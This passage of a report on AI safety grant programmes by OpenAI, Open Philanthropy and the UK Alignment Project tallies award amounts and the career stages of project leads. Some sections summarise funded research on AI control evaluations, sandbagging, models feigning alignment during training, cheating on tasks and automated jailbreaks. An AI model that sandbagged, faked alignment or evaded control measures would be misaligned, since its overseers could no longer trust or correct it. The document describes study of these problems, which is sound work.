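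Li took his doctorate at Princeton in 2022, spent a year as a postdoc at Stanford and joined TTIC as an assistant professor in autumn 2023, a few months before he applied. The research interests in his TTIC profile are mostly in the theory of deep learning. They include why very large networks do well on examples they haven't seen, and "implicit bias", the tendency of a training method to reach one solution when many others fit the data equally well. This background prepared him well to study whether a student model learns its teacher's mistakes or the correct rule, which is also a question about which solution training reaches. Nothing in the profile suggests earlier work on alignment, so Li counts as new to the field.

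Arora, who was Li's doctoral supervisor, is much more senior. He became known for his work in computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers, where he helped prove the PCP theorem, one of the field's central results. He later turned to the theory of deep learning and then language models. In 2023 he and several colleagues found that a tiny fraction of a language model's parameters could account for most of what it had learned from fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). This work is close enough to interpretability to make him a borderline adjacent case.

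The award therefore counts as junior and new if classified by its first-named lead, but as half junior and half tenured if classified by all named leads. TTIC employed Li, so it had the same reason to list him first as Toulouse had to list Smolin first. The tax records don't show who was in charge. Princeton received more than TTIC, but its $420,000 may include other people's awards.

According to the profile, the two planned to explain the phenomenon theoretically and then design better training algorithms. In 2025, with Marko Medvedev, Nathan Srebro and two other researchers, they published a proof that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require a model as capable as GPT-4. They studied simple two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. The student's first layer is much larger than the teacher's. Although the student is trained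 only on the teacher's labels, it can become more accurate than the teacher if training stops before the student learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. The researchers also proved limits on how much the student can outperform the teacher.

The paper is on the grant's exact subject, so the grant probably funded it. It is also useful evidence about the two explanations. The student in the proof has no earlier training, so existing knowledge can't be necessary for the effect. But the proof concerns networks far simpler than a language model, and it leaves open whether a superhuman system would learn what its supervisors meant or only what they would approve of.

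There is a stronger case for calling Li and Arora's project new work than there was for most of NSF's control and verification awards. Like the control theorists, they used skills they already had, but their question was only months old when they applied, so they can't have relabelled a long-running project. OpenAI had turned part of the alignment problem into one that learning theorists could recognise as belonging to their field. Ho's award is on a closely related question. If many of the other awards are too, the grants may have spread OpenAI's own research agenda as much as they widened the field, although two awards are far too few to tell.

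### After the Superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, about a month after Li and Arora's award. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both contributed to the grant announcement, left the company that month. The tax records show that the non-profit paid $4.9 million in Superalignment grants during 2024, so the programme didn't end with the team, but they don't show how much of this OpenAI paid after May.

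The loss probably had more effect on the rest of what OpenAI had promised. It had planned to put the winners in a shared Slack workspace with its alignment researchers and to hold office hours with them. A student working on alignment for the first time would have missed this more than a professor like Arora, who could easily do without it. OpenAI had also hoped to continue the fellowship beyond its first year if it went well, but neither the fellowship nor the grants appear to have had a second round.

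According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), a *New Yorker* investigation reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities on its tax filings. OpenAI's 2024 return still mentions support for alignment and safety research when describing the year's charitable work. Hours after the investigation appeared, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners. The fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, less than half the length of the Superalignment Fellowship, and its priorities include privacy and serious misuse as well as the oversight of AI agents.

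OpenAI has also given money to the UK Alignment Project. It explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it did so partly because the project already had a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed.

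## Open Philanthropy's technical safety calls, 2023–2025

Open Philanthropy publishes short entries for many of its grants, often with the lead's name, while OpenAI's tax records list institutions and amounts but no project leads. Leads are therefore much easier to count for the first of Open Philanthropy's two large technical calls, which opened in November 2023 and funded tests of what AI agents can do. Public entries for 17 of that call's grants account for $18.8 million of the $25 million it gave out. Ten of the 17 went to universities, and assistant professors led at least five of those ten. The second call, in 2025, was for technical AI safety research and had a larger planned budget of $40 million. Only three likely awards from it are known, two to the same professor and one to a non-profit.

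Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It finds many of its grantees through its own contacts, so an AI safety research grant from these years didn't necessarily come through a call. When one did, its entry usually includes a standard sentence identifying the call. A grant counts here only if it has that sentence or other good evidence that it came through a call.

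### Paying for tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by browsing the web or running code, and returns the results to it. A benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well a system performs. When Open Philanthropy opened the call, most benchmarks asked a chatbot self-contained questions. Experts could agree on the scores and still disagree about whether agents would soon outperform most professionals or barely affect the economy. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would narrow this disagreement. Good results should make sceptics more worried, and poor results should somewhat reassure people who expect imminent catastrophe.

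Applicants had to propose tasks that resembled real work, and the hardest ones would ideally take a human expert at least a few hours. Open Philanthropy also wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improved, perhaps through partial credit, so that a benchmark could give some warning. In return, it would accept tests that were expensive to run, needed human graders or had only ten or twenty tasks.

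Anyone could apply, including independent researchers and people at companies. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $300,000 to $3 million per project over six months to two years.

The call excluded much of what people usually mean by alignment research, including proposals to measure a model's values or test whether agents refuse harmful requests. A winner could be an expert in accounting software or hacking with no interest in alignment. The call could therefore bring new people into safety without any of them becoming alignment researchers.

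### Seventeen grants and their leads

All ten university entries name at least one lead, but five of the six organisation entries name nobody. The unnamed leads can still be classified as organisation staff, because that category covers anyone an organisation employs to lead its project. The missing names mainly prevent a count of how many leads were new to safety.

Grant descriptions don't always give a researcher's exact rank. Good Ventures calls Yizheng Chen of the University of Maryland "Professor", but *Evaluating the Use of LLM Agents to Provide Better Software Security*, from Chen's institute there, UMIACS, gives the rank as assistant professor. Open Philanthropy described Tatsunori Hashimoto and Karthik Narasimhan as assistant professors. Hashimoto's entry is available in *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's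 database. Daniel Kang and Najoung Kim were also assistant professors, while Percy Liang and Arvind Narayanan had tenure.

Three university grants have a first-named lead whose career stage is unclear. Graham Neubig was an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon, which appoints some associate professors without tenure, so his title doesn't show whether he had it. Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* lists Alex Leader first and gives no ranks. Good Ventures' *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark* calls all three leads "Professors", but Lorenzo Pacchiardi, the first named, had held research posts at Cambridge and may still have been a postdoc.

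| Host | Named leads | Amount | Stage of first-named lead | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | None | $2,946,250 | Organisation staff | Good Ventures |
| Stanford | Percy Liang | $2,937,000 | Tenured | Good Ventures |
| New York University | Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He | $2,077,350 | Unclassified | Good Ventures |
| Maryland | Yizheng Chen | $1,721,079 | Junior | Good Ventures |
| Center for Open Science | None | $1,700,000 | Organisation staff | Good Ventures |
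| Algorithmic Research Group | None | $1,052,500 | Organisation staff | Good Ventures |
| Princeton | Karthik Narasimhan | $1,045,620 | Junior | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Tatsunori Hashimoto | $880,000 | Junior | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton | Arvind Narayanan | $863,143 | Tenured | Open Philanthropy |
| Illinois | Daniel Kang | $800,000 | Junior | Good Ventures |
| Boston University | Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster | $756,396 | Junior | Good Ventures |
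| Carnegie Mellon | Graham Neubig | $547,452 | Unclassified | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge | Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke | $517,693 | Unclassified | Good Ventures |
| Straumli | Paul Bricman | $400,000 | Organisation staff | Open Philanthropy |
| None (paid to an individual) | Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | Independent | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | None | $100,000 | Organisation staff | Good Ventures |
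| Harmony Intelligence | None | $54,270 | Organisation staff | Good Ventures |

The Forecasting Research Institute's grant supports a collaboration with the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, so an academic may have led the project. This report counts the lead as organisation staff because the institute received the money.

| Stage of first-named lead | Grants | Money | Share of known money |
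|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured faculty | 2 | $3,800,143 | 20% |
| Junior faculty | 5 | $5,203,095 | 28% |
| Academic, stage unclear | 3 | $3,142,495 | 17% |
| Organisation staff | 6 | $6,253,020 | 33% |
| Independent researcher | 1 | $397,350 | 2% |
| Total | 17 | $18,796,103 | 100% |

Assistant professors led more of these projects than tenured professors did, but their grants averaged $1.04 million, compared with $1.9 million for tenured professors. Liang's grant accounts for the whole difference, since Narayanan's was smaller than the assistant professors' average. Because only two leads were tenured, the averages don't show that Open Philanthropy trusted senior people with more money.

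Counting every named lead gives 17 people, which happens to equal the number of grants. Six are junior faculty, four are tenured, one works for an organisation, one is independent and five are unclassified. The additional tenured academics are Hernández-Orallo and Cheke, both on the Cambridge project, and the additional junior faculty member is He He at New York University.

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published the number of grants in the call, but the total funding is public, so the bounds here are on shares of the money rather than shares of project leads. About $6.2 million of the $25 million is missing from the roster, and another $3.1 million went to academics whose career stage is unclear. Assistant professors' share of the total is 21% if they led none of the projects that received this money and 58% if they led all of them. The bounds for tenured professors are 15% and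 53%. Organisations and individuals outside universities received between 27% and 51%.

These figures are approximate because Open Philanthropy presumably rounded its total and has since changed at least one grant. It updated Harmony Intelligence's amount in June 2025, and the new figure of $54,270 is so far below the advertised minimum that the original grant was probably larger. Still, the bounds are much narrower than those for OpenAI's awards. At least a quarter of the money went outside universities, whereas NSF awarded every first-round project to a university.

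The roster is also less biased by reliance on press offices, because its entries come from the funder. A small organisation is about as likely to appear as Stanford if Open Philanthropy published its grant.

### Winners the funder already knew

Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to comment on a draft of the call and thanked 13 of them by name. Two of the 13, Liang and Hashimoto, later led funded projects. A third, Ezra Karger, was research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which received one of the smaller grants.

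The call also cited earlier papers as examples of eligible and ineligible work. Liang co-authored one of the eligible examples, a test of whether agents can do machine-learning research, and Neubig co-authored another, a test of agents on realistic websites. Narasimhan co-authored two of the ineligible examples, which were about designing better agents rather than measuring them. So at least four of the ten university grants went to someone who had commented on the draft or whose work the call discussed.

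This overlap weakens the idea that an open call mainly finds people the funder doesn't already know, since some of these researchers would probably have received money from Open Philanthropy without one. It isn't much evidence of favouritism, because few people had built serious tests of language-model agents by 2023, and a funder that wanted good advice and good applications would have looked to the same people for both.

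Several were also established in safety before the call opened. According to Open Philanthropy, Hashimoto and He had both received grants in its 2021–22 call for alignment projects. Liang had held one of its AI safety grants since 2017. Pacchiardi had published a method for detecting lies by language models in September 2023, two months before the call. Chen, who had worked on making malware detectors robust to attack, counts as adjacent. Of the ten first-named university leads, three were established, one was adjacent and six were unclassified; none was confirmed as new.

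Narasimhan's grant raises a different concern. His research is largely on building capable agents, and a good benchmark helps people who want to improve agents as well as people who worry about them. Open Philanthropy judged that the benefits of new benchmarks outweighed the risk of speeding up dangerous AI. Funding people who build agents made sense if that judgement was right, because they know where agents fail. Otherwise, it made the problem worse, even if it gave more researchers safety funding.

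The strongest evidence for Open Philanthropy's view is that governments used some of the results. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* reports that the British and American AI safety institutes used two benchmarks from the call, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. FutureHouse built LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Liang's group at Stanford built Cybench, which covers hacking. These two groups held the largest grants in the roster. Cybench came out in August 2024, a month after Stanford's award date, so the group must have done much of the work before the award.

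### The 2025 call for technical safety research

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a broader call aimed directly at misalignment, the possibility that AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them. It planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough (*Request for Proposals*, 2025).

The call covered 21 research areas in five groups. The first group involves attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and includes control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would still work if the model tried to get around them. The second covers sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model behaving well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. The third covers understanding or monitoring what happens inside a model. The fourth covers principled methods for predicting behaviour, including estimating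 the probability of actions too rare to show up in ordinary testing. The last contains conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligent systems.

Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and three as having a high bar, including both areas in the last group. It acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its staff knew well. A philosopher or an outsider with an unconventional idea would therefore have been less likely to get funding than a machine-learning researcher willing to run experiments on language models.

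Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics, and pointed out that many researchers had recently moved into safety and done useful work. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. It asked people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money, partly to find out how much demand there was. Unlike NSF, it let applicants submit as many ideas as they liked.

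Promising applicants then wrote a full proposal. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would usually be enough. Larger grants needed more discussion, and Open Philanthropy hoped to decide within about two months of receiving the proposal. The main deadline was 15 April 2025, but staff accepted some late submissions until July and full proposals into September.

### Who could lead a project

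Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. For the smallest grants, researchers could ask for expenses alone, such as API credits, which pay for access to a company's models. A doctoral student paid from elsewhere might need nothing more to run a large experiment, and Open Philanthropy gave extra computing as an example of what graduate students could request. Larger grants were for projects lasting six months to two years, with salaries for the lead and any collaborators. Organisations could apply for general support, and someone with a good enough plan could ask for seed money to start a new one.

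Open Philanthropy also offered start-up money for academic laboratories to new professors and to people still looking for a faculty job. Career stage here means stage at the award date, so a postdoc who applied and became an assistant professor before the award would count as junior faculty.

When a project had several co-leads, one had to submit the expression of interest form and list the others as collaborators, so two equal partners would have appeared in the funder's files as a lead and a collaborator. If Open Philanthropy ever released a list based on these forms, readers could easily count first-named leads, but a count of all leads would probably leave people out.

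Open Philanthropy limited indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for buildings and administration, to 10% of a project's direct costs. On a project with $500,000 of direct costs, the limit would be $50,000, whereas American research universities often charge the federal government more than 50%, or over $250,000. Open Philanthropy suggested that universities that waive these charges for donations could take the money as a gift. This could have put some awards under the name of a university's foundation or fundraising office, as had already happened in the benchmark call, where Cambridge's grant went to Cambridge in America and Kang's went to the University of Illinois Foundation.

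Some newcomers may have received money elsewhere, because Open Philanthropy directed people who wanted to start a career in these subjects to a separate fund for career development and transitions. Even a complete list of winners from the 2025 call would therefore understate how many people the funder helped enter the field that year.

### Three likely awards out of an unknown number

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published a list of winners or said how many there were. The closest thing to a statement from its staff is *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for junior grantmakers on the website of MATS, a research training programme. It puts the technical safety team's total grants in 2025 at more than $150 million, including grants made without a call. If spending on the call stayed near the planned $40 million, it was at most about a quarter of that total.

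The planned budget is almost no guide to the number of winners, because $40 million could fund eight grants at the advertised maximum of $5 million or 800 at the minimum of $50,000.

| Stage of first-named lead | Likely grants | Published money |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured faculty | 2, both to one person | None |
| Organisation staff | 1 | $1,100,000 |
| Junior faculty, postdoc, student or independent | None identified | None |
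| Total | 3 | $1,100,000 |

The published grants total less than 3% of what Open Philanthropy planned to spend, so this table does not establish that the call favoured tenured professors or failed to reach students.

The table leaves out other Open Philanthropy grants on similar subjects from around the same time. The largest is a $3.39 million gift to Berkeley for a test of AI hacking abilities, led by Dawn Song. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* attributes it to a separate 2025 call on evaluating capabilities. Including it would have quadrupled the published money in the table and made it look as if most of the call's money went to professors.

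It is less clear whether some other grants came through the call. Emma Pierson, also at Berkeley, received $499,597 to look for features of prompts that lead models to give harmful answers. The method extracts patterns from text and has a language model describe them as hypotheses that people can test. The subject fits the call closely, but the grant entry, copied in Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior*, doesn't mention any call. Brad Knox, a research associate professor at the University of Texas at Austin, received a Coefficient Giving grant to study the beliefs, values and decisions of artificial agents. Wolman (2025), in *Good Systems Scholar Refines Alignment Research*, reports that Knox is using it partly to co-lead a two-year institute connecting academics with the AI safety community. Knox's grant might have come through the call or through a private conversation.

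A third possible award is a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for "Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory", which Open Philanthropy lists without naming a lead. The most obvious candidate is Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist there who had spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI. He would be a tenured, established lead, but his role can't be confirmed from the title alone, and guessing based on fame would tend to overcount senior professors. All three grants are excluded from the count.

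### Two grants to an Ohio State professor

In September 2025, Ohio State University's College of Engineering announced that Huan Sun, an associate professor, had won two Open Philanthropy grants, whose amounts are not public. The grants very probably came through the 2025 call. The date fits, and Granted AI, a grant-search site, describes the programme behind them as one for technical research on misalignment, in wording close to the call's. This is weaker evidence than an entry from the funder would be.

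One grant is for research on computer-use agents, which operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. These agents can go wrong in ordinary use as well as under attack. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete files the user needed. One of the call's priority areas was finding inputs that make an agent competently do something its developers had clearly tried to prevent, especially inputs that could arise naturally.

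The other grant funds research on why transformers, the type of network behind most language models, fail at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. For example, to give the first language of the novelist who wrote *The Trial*, a model has to identify Franz Kafka and then retrieve his first language, German. A model that can state each fact separately may still fail to combine them unless it writes down the intermediate step.

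Whether a model can chain many steps together silently may matter for safety as well as capabilities. If it can't, it has to do its complicated planning in writing, where people can read it. The call included an area on models that are weak without written reasoning and much stronger with it. A better understanding of this limitation could help researchers preserve it or developers remove it.

Sun counts as established by the time of the 2025 call because Sun and a student had published a method for automatically producing jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, in 2024 and presented it as safety research. Sun had also helped create Mind2Web, a set of web tasks for agents that Open Philanthropy's 2023 call cited as an example of an eligible benchmark.

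One tenured faculty member leads both Ohio State awards. Students will probably run most of the experiments, and some may be new to safety research, but a count of leads doesn't include them.

### Redwood's unnamed collaborators

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley known for its work on AI control, received $1.1 million to collaborate with outside researchers on projects related to the 2025 call. AI control is the subject of one of the call's priority areas. Good Ventures says the grant came through the call but doesn't name the researchers or say how many there are.

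The wording fits two different arrangements. Redwood might be advising people who won their own grants in the call, in which case the collaborators are already on the full list of winners and Redwood's grant mainly pays for its staff's time. Or Redwood might be choosing the collaborators and passing money on to them, in which case this one entry could cover up to 22 projects at the call's usual minimum of $50,000, each with its own lead.

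The count records the award as going to one established organisation whose staff lead the work, which fairly describes who is responsible to the funder. But if the second arrangement is the right one, the people doing the research could all be students or independent researchers, and some could be new to safety. Redwood would be a sensible place to send them, because a newcomer can write a good 300-word proposal without knowing which experiments safety researchers have already tried.

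### An independent researcher with a large grant

Matthew Kenney's award from the benchmark call is the only known grant to an individual in either call. Open Philanthropy recommended $397,350 for tests of how well agents can speed up AI research and development. The main reason to count Kenney as independent is that the grant entry lists no host, but a person who receives a grant individually can still have a job elsewhere.

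The grant is large for one person, at more than two and a half times OpenAI's $150,000 student fellowship, but it probably had to cover a good deal of model access as well as living costs. An agent attempting hours of research may call a model hundreds of times and need specialised chips to train its own models. Narayanan's team at Princeton had $863,143 for a benchmark on the same subject, as well as a university's computers and students.

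A second grant seems to fund the same project. In August 2024, the Algorithmic Research Group received $1,052,500 for evaluations described in almost exactly the same words as Kenney's. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* doesn't name a lead, but Kenney is the most likely one. Together, the two grants total about $1.45 million, more than all but five of the other grants in the roster.

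If Kenney led both projects, he moved from independent researcher to organisation staff between the two awards without changing subject, and Open Philanthropy had already funded him when it made the second. The Algorithmic Research Group's grant followed support from September 2023, two months before the benchmark call opened. If that support was the grant to Kenney, Open Philanthropy credited the call with an award it had already made, and the only independent researcher in the roster didn't come in through the open call.

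## The UK Alignment Project, 2025–26

Like Open Philanthropy's calls, the UK's Alignment Project was open to independent researchers, but it required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the organisation holding the grant. It funded 60 projects out of more than 800 applications. Public notices identify the leads or host organisations of 11 of the 60. University academics lead nine of these, and staff of a research institute and a non-profit lead the other two. Three of the 11 first-named leads appear to have been new to AI safety, more than in any of the American programmes. All three already had faculty posts in economics or physics.

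### The money

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. The fund offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, and its partners were willing to consider larger grants. The initial £15 million (about $20 million) was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's technical alignment and oversight grants for the previous year at around $12 million.

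In February 2026 new partners brought total funding to £27 million. The largest known contribution was £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI said its money would increase the number of awards in the current round and that it had no influence over the selection.

If the fund spent all £27 million on the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000. At that average, OpenAI's money paid for about 12 projects, and the original £15 million would have paid for only 33. Money added after the launch may therefore have funded nearly half of the projects. A fund that can support more applicants can take more chances on unfamiliar people, but the announcement doesn't identify which projects the extra money paid for.

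Companies could also apply, but they might receive venture capital, whereas universities and non-profits would typically receive grants. The institute describes its 60 winners as grant awardees, so a start-up that received venture capital might not be counted among them.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60.

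| Stage | Projects | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | | |
| Shortlisted | 101 | At most 12.6% | At most 12.6% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% | At most 7.5% |

The overall success rate was about four times that of OpenAI's Fast Grants. About 700 of the 740 or more rejections came in the first stage, before applicants had written a full proposal.

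At that point the reviewers had only a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned outputs and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed the five pieces of the team's earlier work most relevant to the proposed research. These didn't have to be about alignment, so an economist who wanted to apply auction theory to AI could list papers on auctions.

The research sponsors, who would later help the shortlisted teams, also reviewed these forms. They had one week between the deadline and the results, or about 160 applications per working day between them, though they could have started on early applications before the deadline. As with OpenAI's four-week promise, this pace may have favoured applicants whose names or universities the reviewers recognised. Applicants rejected at this stage received no individual feedback, so a newcomer with a good idea would have had no way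 to find out that they had explained it badly.

Shortlisted teams got much more help, each working with a sponsor for three or four weeks on the project's scope, methods, risks and budget. This was probably most useful to people who knew their own subject well but knew little about alignment, and it may partly explain why 59% of the shortlist succeeded. The extra money is a simpler explanation, since with only 33 awards the success rate at this stage would have been 33%.

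The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government. Applications came from 42 countries, but many of the other 34 may have sent only one or two each.

### What the rules asked of a lead

The employment rule kept most doctoral students from leading projects, except in countries where universities employ them. It also limited postdocs, whose contracts had to last as long as the grant. The UK AI Security Institute recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the rest. A postdoc with one year left could lead a short project, but would need a contract extension to lead a two-year one. The funding agreement would also end if the lead moved to another university during the project. This was a greater risk for postdocs, who often have to move when their contracts run out, than for tenured professors, who can usually postpone a move.

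Some of the funding terms also suited large, established groups. The fund paid monthly in arrears, so the host had to cover salaries first, which is easy for a university but may be hard for a two-person non-profit. Projects normally had to start about two weeks after the agreement was signed, which is much easier for a laboratory that already has staff. When applicants complained about this in a webinar, the institute replied that applicants could build recruitment time into their plans, and that new faculty members who were still hiring could ask for a later start.

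Independent researchers could apply alone or in pairs, and the institute stated no preference between one person and a large team. It would usually find them an organisation to receive and manage the money. The rule for lead applicants suggests that this organisation also had to employ them, but this isn't clear. If so, an independent winner would look like an ordinary employee on a list of awards, and only their CV would show that they had been independent.

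The UK AI Security Institute was less encouraging to people changing careers. Its application guidance had welcomed applicants who were just beginning to explore alignment. But when someone asked about career changers without much research experience, the institute answered that approval was less likely without evidence of "successfully delivering work in the field". The two statements are compatible if "the field" can mean the applicant's own. The fund wanted people who were new to alignment but had research experience. It also refused to pay for training, because it expected teams to have the skills they needed.

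Nine days after the launch, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, addressed users of Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), he told them that the fund aimed to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification working on safety, including people who had never worked on it before. The call itself was broader than his list. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, encouraged proposals from anyone who saw a connection between their own research and the fund's problems.

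### Eleven of the 60 projects

The count below is a partial sample, drawn from the three projects that the institute's announcement describes and from notices by universities, research institutes and CIFAR. A complete count would use the full list of awardees, which the announcement links to.

| Named leads | Host | Stage of first-named lead | Field of the project | Safety background of first-named lead |
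|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Smolin, Piotr Dworczak | Toulouse, Northwestern | Junior | Economics | New (borderline) |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Yale, MIT | Tenured | Economics | New |
| Zhijing Jin | Toronto | Unclassified | Game theory | Unclassified |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Stanford | Tenured | Physics | New |
| Yonatan Kahn | Toronto | Unclassified | Physics | Unclassified |
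| John Duchi, Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari | Stanford | Tenured | Statistics | Adjacent |
| Linglong Kong | Alberta | Unclassified | Statistics | Unclassified |
| Bei Jiang | Alberta | Unclassified | Statistics | Unclassified |
| Ben Van Roy | Stanford | Tenured | Machine learning | Established |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Organisation staff | Machine learning | Established (probable) |
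| Not named | LawZero | Organisation staff | Machine learning | Established (probable) |

Four of the first-named leads are tenured, one is junior faculty, four are Canadian academics whose ranks the announcements don't give, and two are organisation staff. Counting the Tübingen group leaders as junior faculty would raise the number of junior faculty to two and lower the number of organisation staff to one.

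The 11 projects have 17 named lead positions, held by 16 people because Van Roy has two. Tenured academics hold nine of the 17, just over half, but only four of the 11 first-named positions. Of the other eight lead positions, four belong to the Canadians of unclear rank, three to organisation staff and one to junior faculty. Senior professors in this sample often share a project with one another.

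With 49 projects missing, the bounds for the whole round are very wide.

| First-named leads | Known | Lowest possible share of 60 | Highest possible share of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured faculty | 4 | 7% | 95% |
| Junior faculty | 1 | 2% | 90% |
| Organisation staff | 2 | 3% | 85% |
| Postdocs, students and independent researchers together | 0 | 0% | 82% |
| New to safety | 3 | 5% | 93% |

The employment rule makes a figure near 82% very unlikely for the fourth row. But it doesn't rule out postdocs, and the sample doesn't show how many of them won grants.

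The sample is also geographically uneven. Its hosts are in the United States, Canada, France and Germany, half of the eight countries with winners. None is in Britain, although British universities presumably did well in their own government's fund. Canada makes up a large part of the sample because CIFAR published its awards separately. Stanford has three of the 11 projects, and two of those appear in a single notice from Stanford MS&E.

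Acknowledgements in papers point to other awards but don't identify who leads them. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which is about interactive proofs, acknowledges support from the Alignment Project. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and can catch false claims without redoing all of the prover's work. People might one day use such a method to check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. This is the kind of complexity theory that Irving hoped to attract. The paper doesn't closely match any of the 11 projects, so it probably comes from a twelfth.

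*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) credits both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. The institute allowed applicants to have other funding if they declared it. Adding the programmes' counts together could therefore count some project leads twice.

### Economists and an AI with private information

Bergemann, at Yale, and Morris, at MIT, hold named professorships in economics. Neither has a known paper, grant or post on AI safety from before the call, so both count as new to the field unless earlier work is found. They work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't. For example, an auctioneer doesn't know how much each bidder would pay, but can choose rules that make it best to bid honestly. They also work on information design, where the rule-maker decides what each participant gets to know.

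An AI developer has a similar problem. It can't directly observe what a system is trying to do or everything the system can do, and a misaligned system might gain by hiding either. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the project has two strands. The first models how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. The second is about memory. Developers can build a system that deliberately forgets, which no employer can demand of a person, so there may be ways to shape AI behaviour that economists have never had reason to study.

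*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) examines sandbagging, in which an AI system hides its abilities by deliberately doing badly. The designer in the model doesn't know how capable the system is or how far its goals differ from hers. If more capable systems also have goals closer to hers, she can do as well as she would if she knew both. This result is encouraging, but many safety researchers worry about the opposite case, in which the most capable systems have the goals furthest from the designer's.

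The paper also considers the value of improvements in alignment, interpretability and control. Each improvement changes what the designer believes about the system's bias, and therefore which rules are best. A new interpretability method could be worth little under the old rules but much more under rules that use it. Another part examines using a weaker AI to discipline a stronger one, which is close to the question OpenAI paid Li and Arora to study.

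Mechanism design assumes that participants pursue fairly stable goals and respond to incentives, and it's reasonable to doubt whether language models do. A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question, and a rule that would restrain a calculating agent might not reliably affect a chatbot. The economists' best reply is probably that the assumption should fit better as systems become more capable and pursue goals more consistently, and alignment research is mostly about such systems. But this is a prediction about future systems that a theorem can't confirm.

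Even so, this looks much less like relabelling than NSF's control and verification awards did. Bergemann and Morris use methods they have used for years, but sandbagging and interpretability are AI safety problems with no obvious place in their earlier field. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), by other researchers, cited the economists' paper in the month it appeared. Australia's industry department, one of the fund's partners, paid for that research, but the paper's acknowledgements don't mention the Alignment Project, so it isn't included in the count.

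Smolin and Dworczak also study an adviser whose motives the user can't see, so both economics awards in the sample treat a misaligned system as an agent with private information. Economists could contribute to alignment in other ways, such as by studying competition between AI companies. Two awards out of 60 are too few to tell whether the fund preferred this approach or whether universities and the institute just chose to publicise these two.

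### The four Canadian awards

CIFAR funded four projects in the round, giving each C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year. That is about a fifth of the average award. CIFAR committed C$1 million in total, enough for the first year of all four projects and about half of the second. LawZero, based in Montreal, hosts another project, so at least five of the 60 projects have Canadian hosts.

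Jiang's project is the easiest to connect to a practical safety problem. Some failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester needs about 3/p tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or three million tests if the failure happens once in a million conversations. A model that holds ten million conversations a day would fail this way about ten times a day.

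Statisticians in other fields have long used standard tools to estimate the risk of events they have rarely or never observed. Jiang plans to apply these tools to language models, where few people have used them. Open Philanthropy also requested work on this problem in its 2025 call. These tools rely on an assumption about how common failures relate to rare ones, but a jailbreak that depends on one peculiar phrase may have little in common with the failures that testers can observe.

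Kong will study whether developers can correct a model's bad behaviour, such as cheating on tasks or appearing aligned while pursuing something else, by training it further after release. He will look for statistical conditions under which a small number of corrective examples is enough. CIFAR describes the aim as finding out whether corrective training can be a trustworthy safety mechanism or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards.

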